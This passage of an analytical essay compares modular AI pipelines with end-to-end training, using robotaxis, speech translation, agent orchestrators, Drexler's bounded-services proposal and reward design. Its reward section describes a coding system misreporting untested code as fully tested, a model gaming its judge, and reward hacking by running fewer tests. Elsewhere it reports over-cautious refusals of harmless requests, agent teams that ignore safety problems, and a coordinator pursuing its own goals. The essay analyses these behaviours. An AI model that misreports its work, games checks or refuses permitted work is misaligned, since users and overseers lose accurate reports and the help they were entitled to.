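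Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. In July 2026 the company announced 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The total passed one million miles by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 24 driverless crashes in reports to the US road safety regulator, over nearly 2 million miles through September. About six happened in May and June, before the July announcement, so Tesla evidently didn't consider them notable.

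These figures give about 12 crashes per million miles, nine times the rate in the Waymo study. The comparison is unreliable because reports to the regulator include crashes that other drivers caused, and the study may have counted only some kinds of crash. Tesla's rate also fell quickly if both mileage figures are right, with about 18 crashes in the first million miles and 6 in most of the second. Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, then had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, but nobody can calculate a rate without the mileage.

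Even a perfectly measured gap between Waymo and Tesla wouldn't show which architecture is better, because the companies differ in other ways. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and Axios reports that its models perceived their surroundings much better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with some of these removed. Waymo also has far more driverless experience. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October, while Waymo was driving seven times as many nationally. Since both companies now train their main models end to end, neither company's record tests Mobileye's approach of optimizing each model for its own subtask.

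In addition to its network, Tesla's service depends on human operators who can drive the cars remotely. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them after the safety monitors had left the cars. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, described a remote operator driving.

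Academic experiments can hold the sensors and data constant, but they have other limitations. In 2023, Hu and colleagues trained perception, prediction and planning in one network called UniAD. Its plans were safest when the network also had to predict where other road users would go, which suggests that the traditional stages are still useful as training targets inside a single network. The same year, Dauner and colleagues won a planning competition in simulation with a planner made mostly of hand-written rules. The competition supplied perfect information about the surroundings, so it couldn't reveal the perception errors that occur in a real pipeline. Many other studies score a plan against a recording of a human driver. Waymo considers such recordings insufficient because the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car.

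### Speech translation, where pipelines still compete

Speech translation is a good test because the assembled version is simple, with one model transcribing the speech and another translating the text. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 such pipelines with four models that translate speech directly and six *speech language models*, which are language models extended to accept audio. All had fewer than 32 billion weights. The tests covered 13 language pairs and difficulties such as noise, accents and hesitation.

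The table below shows some of the results on ordinary speech. The scores are automatic estimates of quality out of 100. When two systems differ by two points, people agree about 90% of the time that the higher-scoring one is better. The last column shows results on online video clips, many with background noise.

| System | Type | From English | Into English | Online videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
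| Seamless | Direct | 88.6 | 88.3 | 26.6 |
| Seamless, then Aya | Pipeline | 93.2 | 91.1 | 36.6 |
| Whisper, then Aya | Pipeline | 93.2 | 92.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Speech language model | 82.2 | 80.6 | 38.0 |
| Voxtral | Speech language model | 94.7 | 91.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Speech language model | 94.4 | 93.5 | 66.3 |

Papi and colleagues concluded that pipelines were the most reliable overall, although the newest speech language models matched or beat them in some cases. Direct models trained only for speech did worse than both. The best systems all had a strong language model, either inside the network or at the end of a pipeline.

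The pipelines also showed the practical benefit of replaceable parts. One test measured how much less accurately a system handled sentences about women than sentences about men. With Whisper as the transcriber and the language model Gemma 3 as the translator, the gap was 26.1%. Replacing Gemma 3 with Tower+, a language model specialized for translation, changed the gap to −3.9%, slightly in women's favour. The same replacement also reduced the gap with every other transcriber.

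By 2026, single models had improved relative to pipelines. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) tested systems that produce spoken translations. Qwen3-Omni, a single model, scored 0.880 for translation into English, compared with 0.861 and 0.852 for two pipelines. Its speech in other languages also sounded much more natural, scoring 4.32 on a five-point scale against 2.66 and 2.41. The pipelines used different language models and voices, so the design may not account for the whole difference.

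Pipelines weren't always better when data was scarce, either. For Nigerian languages, *NaijaS2ST* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 and a fine-tuned version of Seamless both translated speech into text better than a pipeline, in which transcription errors carried over into the translation. For spoken output, however, the best results came from a pipeline of Gemini 3.1 followed by a separate speech synthesizer.

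*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether these single models work differently inside. It compared speech language models with pipelines built on the same language model, which removes the most obvious confound. One model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its matching pipeline. Its activations contained a representation of the text, and its outputs depended on that representation, so in effect it had learned to transcribe first. Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently, so this isn't true of all such models. The pipelines did better than the speech models when there was background noise.

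A transcript leaves out tone of voice, which a single model could in principle use. The models in this study kept information about tone but failed to use it. The study attributes this to their training, which did little to encourage its use. End-to-end training removes the narrow interface between parts, but a system benefits only if the training tasks require information that the interface would have discarded.

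### Orchestrators, tools and teams of agents

Some recent assembled systems use a trained controller to direct existing models. NVIDIA's ToolOrchestra (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion weights to call search tools, mathematics and coding specialists, and large general models, including GPT-5. The resulting system scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, at less than half the cost of GPT-5, which scored 35.1%.

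The controller learned to work with the other models, but they did not adjust to it. This setup falls between a fixed pipeline and end-to-end training. It avoids some of the weakness of the routers in LLMRouterBench because the controller can call several models in turn and read their answers. But GPT-5 was one of those models, so the result shows that a small model can use a large one economically, not that narrow specialists could replace the large one.

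Teams of agents raise the same question. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on its internal research tasks. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and in a separate analysis, token use explained most of the variation in performance between runs. The helpers were also general models. They split up the work, for example by looking up different companies, but each could have done any part of it.

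Tools such as search engines, calculators and proof checkers are more clearly separate. Developers train the language model to use the tool. Nobody trains a calculator together with the model, which would be pointless because the calculator's interface loses no information and its answers are exact. The assembled parts that have lasted best around frontier models tend to take a precise input, give an output that is easy to trust, and do a job that doesn't change with the rest of the task. A skill that grasps a cup for another skill to pour from has none of these properties.

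### How far the trend supports the conclusion

In most of these cases the single system came later and had more computation, more data or both, so it is hard to tell how much of its lead came from being trained as a whole. Comparisons that control for more factors give smaller or more mixed results. The assembled translator did better when there was little training data, and Ultravox performed as well as the pipeline it was compared with. In the matched language-model experiments, jointly trained models and combined specialists usually scored within a point or two of each other on separate skills.

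Systems called "end-to-end" also often involve a lot of hand-made work. OpenAI Five had scripts for buying items, VPT needed a separate network to label its videos, and speech language models usually start from a sound encoder and a language model that were trained separately. The training data can also come from a pipeline. *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs* (2025) made extra training examples by running transcripts through a translation model and discarding the poor translations. A direct system trained this way gets some of its skill from the separate components it might replace, as did the single household-robot policy that learned from a chain of skills.

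Unpublished failures could make the trend look stronger than it is. Suppose 30% of attempts to replace a pipeline with a single network succeed, and researchers publish every success but only one failure in ten. Then 81% of published attempts (30 of every 37) will be successes. *Habitat 2.0* reports the failure of its whole-job policies mainly because they served as a baseline for its chain of skills. The same bias affects the evidence for assembled systems, since people who propose a new way of joining specialists seldom publish the versions that didn't work.

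The largest language models are pretrained as one network with one loss, but several, including DeepSeek-V4, also learned from separately trained specialists. This complicates the comparison further, because people cite the largest models as the clearest success of training as a whole.

A self-driving company could run a much better test than any of these. It would make two copies of a set of trained modules. In the first copy, each module would continue training on its own target, while in the second, all the modules would train together on the quality of the driving. Both would use the same sensors, recordings, computing time and safety checker, and both would drive in a simulator where traffic reacts to them. If the second copy drove better, the company could change the first so that its modules passed on probabilities as well as decisions. Any remaining gap would show how much driving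 quality is lost when modules never adjust to one another.

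## Rewarding each skill separately

Anyone designing a general system has to choose between giving each part its own target and giving all the parts a shared one. Separate rewards are easier to write and check, and they make faults easier to trace, but they leave out anything that isn't the job of a single skill.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

The fullest argument for building general capability from separate parts is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", a collection of AI systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Each service has limits on its task, time and resources, but a translation service may still have broad knowledge of history or engineering. The collection as a whole is general because one of the services develops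 new ones. When no existing service covers a task, the development service trains a new system or combines existing ones.

Many people expected a single general agent to outperform such a collection because its abilities would be better integrated. Drexler replied that a single agent also needs some mechanism to coordinate its vision, planning and language. Putting that mechanism inside one opaque system hides the coordination problem but doesn't simplify it, and a mechanism that works there could also coordinate separate services. No single task needs every ability, so customers would gain little from having them all in one agent.

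Drexler also saw safety advantages, because developers could test each part separately, reuse the reliable ones and have independent systems check one another's work. But interactions between services might produce agent-like behaviour that nobody designed, and people could use the services to build dangerous agents.

### Would unified agents win anyway?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that bounded services are hard to make safe individually if they are powerful, and hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent if they are weak. Many tasks don't divide cleanly. For example, to write his reply to Drexler, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on wide background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing.

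Ngo accepts that a general system might contain modules, but objects to requiring that people specify or even understand each module's job. A system that learns its own divisions would probably do better. Many services would also need the same underlying abilities, so it would be efficient to unify the services.

A further difficulty is that the service coordinating the others needs a broad understanding of the world, and may need training on very long tasks to carry out complex plans. If it pursues goals of its own, it can use all the other services to achieve them, even if each of those is narrow.

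Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thinks Drexler is right that structured systems will come first, because they need less computing power. But Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects a unified agent to do better at most tasks once someone can build one, since end-to-end training had already outperformed structured approaches in computer vision and language. However, the end-to-end systems usually also had more data or computation.

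Gwern Branwen's earlier essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* criticizes a different proposal, "tool AI", which would only supply information and leave all actions to people. Branwen argues that human approval becomes a bottleneck. If people's checks take half of a process's time, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. Branwen also argues that systems that act learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and how long to work on each problem. This second argument has little force against Drexler's services, which can act and in some cases be agents, but the first applies wherever a person has to approve each hand-off.

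Developers' work since 2019 partly supports both sides. They train specialists on separate rewards, as Drexler's account would suggest, but they start from one general model and often distil the specialists back into one, which fits Ngo's point about shared abilities. Ngo was also right that combining skills is hard, but in Wang and colleagues' tests on composed tasks, it was about as hard with joint reinforcement learning as with distillation.

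### Where separate rewards have been enough

DeepSeek and Upstage both combined their specialists without using any task reward in that step. The AI company Reflection did the same for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights, and published scores for the separate experts as well as the combined model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two experts trained from the same checkpoint. The agentic expert learned programming, mathematics, science and web search. The alignment expert learned safety, factual accuracy, instruction following and helpful conversation. Reflection then fine-tuned a student on examples from both experts and distilled them into it.

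| Benchmark | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 80.6 | – | 81.1 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service with tools) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |

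The combined model kept nearly all of both experts' skills. The banking result might even show composition, since serving a bank's customers takes both tool use and attention to instructions. During distillation, Reflection split the supervision of some tool-use tasks between the experts, 60% to the agentic one and 40% to the other. But Reflection gives no banking score for the agentic expert, so the combined model may have just copied the better expert.

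In practice, developers separate groups of skills and still have to balance several rewards within each group, so "one reward per skill" is also a simplification. Reflection's alignment expert learned from many rewards that often conflicted. For example, an overly cautious model refuses harmless requests, while one that is too eager to help guesses at facts. Reflection balanced these rewards within the one expert, with frequent human evaluation. Motif Technologies likewise trained its six reinforcement-learning specialists on 13 domains of checkable tasks.

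### What separate rewards leave out

A simple equation from Reflection helps explain what happens to behaviour that a reward doesn't cover. Let π be the share of a model's answers that show some behaviour, and let g be how much better those answers score than the alternatives, in standard deviations. Then, during reinforcement learning,

rate of change of log[π / (1 − π)] ≈ c × g × π(1 − π)

where c is a constant of the training method. If g is positive the behaviour spreads, and if g is negative it dies out. If g is zero, it stays about as common as it was before. Reflection measured π and g at the start of training and used them to predict which kinds of misbehaviour different rewards would strengthen or suppress.

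Suppose a robot's picking skill bumps a door shut in 30% of its runs, and the reward is the same whether or not the door shuts. Training then doesn't discourage this, even if the next skill needs the door open. The designer can add a reward for ending in a state from which the next skill can start, but must know what that skill requires.

Separate rewards also don't teach a system when to use a skill, because the system practises each skill only on tasks that call for it. Reflection trained the alignment expert on customer-service tasks, some of which required it to ask the user for missing information. The expert then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, because the same weights handled both kinds of conversation. To correct this, Reflection added penalties for needless questions and for asking for clarification instead of answering.

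Finally, adding up separate rewards can give a high score to a response that fails as a whole. Some of Reflection's writing and planning tasks had about 22 criteria. If the criteria are averaged, a response that meets 20 of the 22 earns 91% of the reward, even if the two it misses make it useless. Reflection got fully successful responses more often by rewarding only responses that met every criterion.

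### An example: reporting what was tested

Suppose a developer rewards a coding skill for its pass rate on the tests it runs, and a writing skill for clarity. A user asks the system to repair a payment program and report honestly on what it tested. The coding skill runs 34 of the program's 40 tests and skips the six that need a network connection. All 34 pass, so it gets full reward, and it hands over the code with a note that the tests passed. The writing skill turns the note into a clear but false report that the program is fully tested, and it also scores well on its own reward.

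The first fault is in the hand-off. The writing skill can't mention the six missing tests because it never learned about them. The developer can fix this by passing on the complete test log, preferably one written by the testing program itself. The writing skill then has two options:

| Report | Clarity score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests passed." | 0.9 | No |
| "34 of 40 tests ran and passed. Six need a network connection and did not run." | 0.8 | Yes |

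The clarity reward is higher for the false report. In Reflection's equation, g is positive, so false reports will become more common although nobody meant to reward them. The system also chose the wrong skill, and neither reward covers that choice. It could have set up a network connection and run the six tests before writing anything.

The developer therefore needs a reward for the finished job. This could be the average of three scores, each 0 or 1, for working code, a clear report and a true report. But then a clear but false report about working code gets two-thirds, the same as a clear and honest report that the code is still broken. If the reward requires all three, both cases get zero, so the system gets no reward for admitting failure.

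Reflection faced a similar problem with factual questions. It gave the model 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The same scheme could reward a true claim that the program works with 1, an honest statement of doubt with 0.5 and a false claim with 0. For payment software, though, 50% confidence is too low. Raising the reward for doubt to 0.9 would require 90% confidence, but would leave little to gain from repairing the program. A better option is to leave it at 0.5 and give a false claim −4. If p is the chance that the program works, claiming success has an expected reward of

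p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

which is greater than 0.5 only when p is above 0.9.

Whoever scores the report has to compare it with the test log and ignore how confident it sounds. Reflection first tried a reward that distinguished confident answers from hedged ones, and the model learned to exploit the judge's reliance on wording. The coding reward can also be gamed. If it is based on the share of executed tests that pass, the model can raise it by running fewer tests. Reflection had a separate judge model review solutions that passed the automatic checks, and that judge could veto the reward.

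The developer can still keep the separate rewards. The model can learn most of its coding skill from tests alone, and the developer can use the combined reward in a shorter final stage on complete jobs. But someone has to write and score those jobs, which is the work that separate rewards seemed to avoid.

### Does safety combine like other skills?

Safety is awkward to add as a separate skill because, unlike mathematics, it has to hold in every domain, including those that belong to other specialists. Merging preserves skills best when each specialist's change affects only its own kind of input. But a safety change that affected only obviously harmful questions would leave the model's behaviour on coding tasks unchanged, even when the task was to write malware.

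In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues tested several popular merging methods on language models and found that they passed on unsafe behaviour along with expertise. To fix this, they treated safety as one more skill to retain, generating safety examples and using them, together with examples from each domain, to set the proportions of the merge. Merging can also repair safety. In 2025, Djuhera and colleagues blended layers from a safety-trained model into models that fine-tuning had made less safe, but only where the fine-tuned layers had moved away from safe behaviour.

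Beam shows how hard it is to judge whether safety survives distillation. Reinforcement learning made the alignment expert refuse harmful requests 8.3% more often, in relative terms, but also made it comply with harmless requests 10.5% less often. The expert's safety training contained five harmful requests for every harmless one, which may have made it too cautious. Distillation then lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. The combined model therefore kept a little under half of the expert's gain in refusing harmful requests, which is a poor recovery rate, but it also lost most of the expert's excessive caution. The released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

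Reflection also looked for what it calls "split-braining", in which the combined model behaves like one expert or the other depending on the style of the prompt. It put difficult reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and saw no significant drop in reasoning. However, the models sometimes did not adjust to small changes in a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment expert. This is more worrying for safety than a drop in reasoning would be, because the model has to keep the alignment expert's restraint even in the middle of a long programming job.

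### Interference in joint training

Morrison and colleagues argue that joint training can also weaken safety, because when one model goes through every stage, late reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can erode the safety it learned earlier. Their combined model, BAR, kept the separately trained safety expert's skill and scored higher on safety than the model retrained on everything. When they added the experts one at a time, adding the safety expert raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and changed no other category by more than two points.

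The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the joint model's lower score is indirect. In the separate experts, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the safety score from 72.7 to 75.4, while reinforcement learning on code lowered it from 77.3 to 75.3. Neither expert had been through the dedicated safety training, so these small changes don't show how reinforcement learning affects the safety score of a model that has. Scoring the joint model's safety before and after its mathematics and code stages would test the explanation directly.

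### When every agent is safe by itself

Separate safety training can also fail without any change to the weights. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and Matthews, 2026) compared single language-model agents with teams of them and found that the teams acted less safely. More capable models did not show a clear improvement. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on one task and the smallest on another.

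Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check for safety failures in the system as a whole, and more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's. The six skipped tests in the payment program could similarly go unreported if each agent assumed another had dealt with them.

Neither having the agents criticize one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. This raises doubts about Drexler's plan to have services check each other, although that plan relies on diverse, independent checkers, and agents built on the same model may share blind spots. Safety returned to the level of a single agent when one agent was made responsible for the safety of the whole system, or when a coordinating agent published a document of safety requirements for the team.
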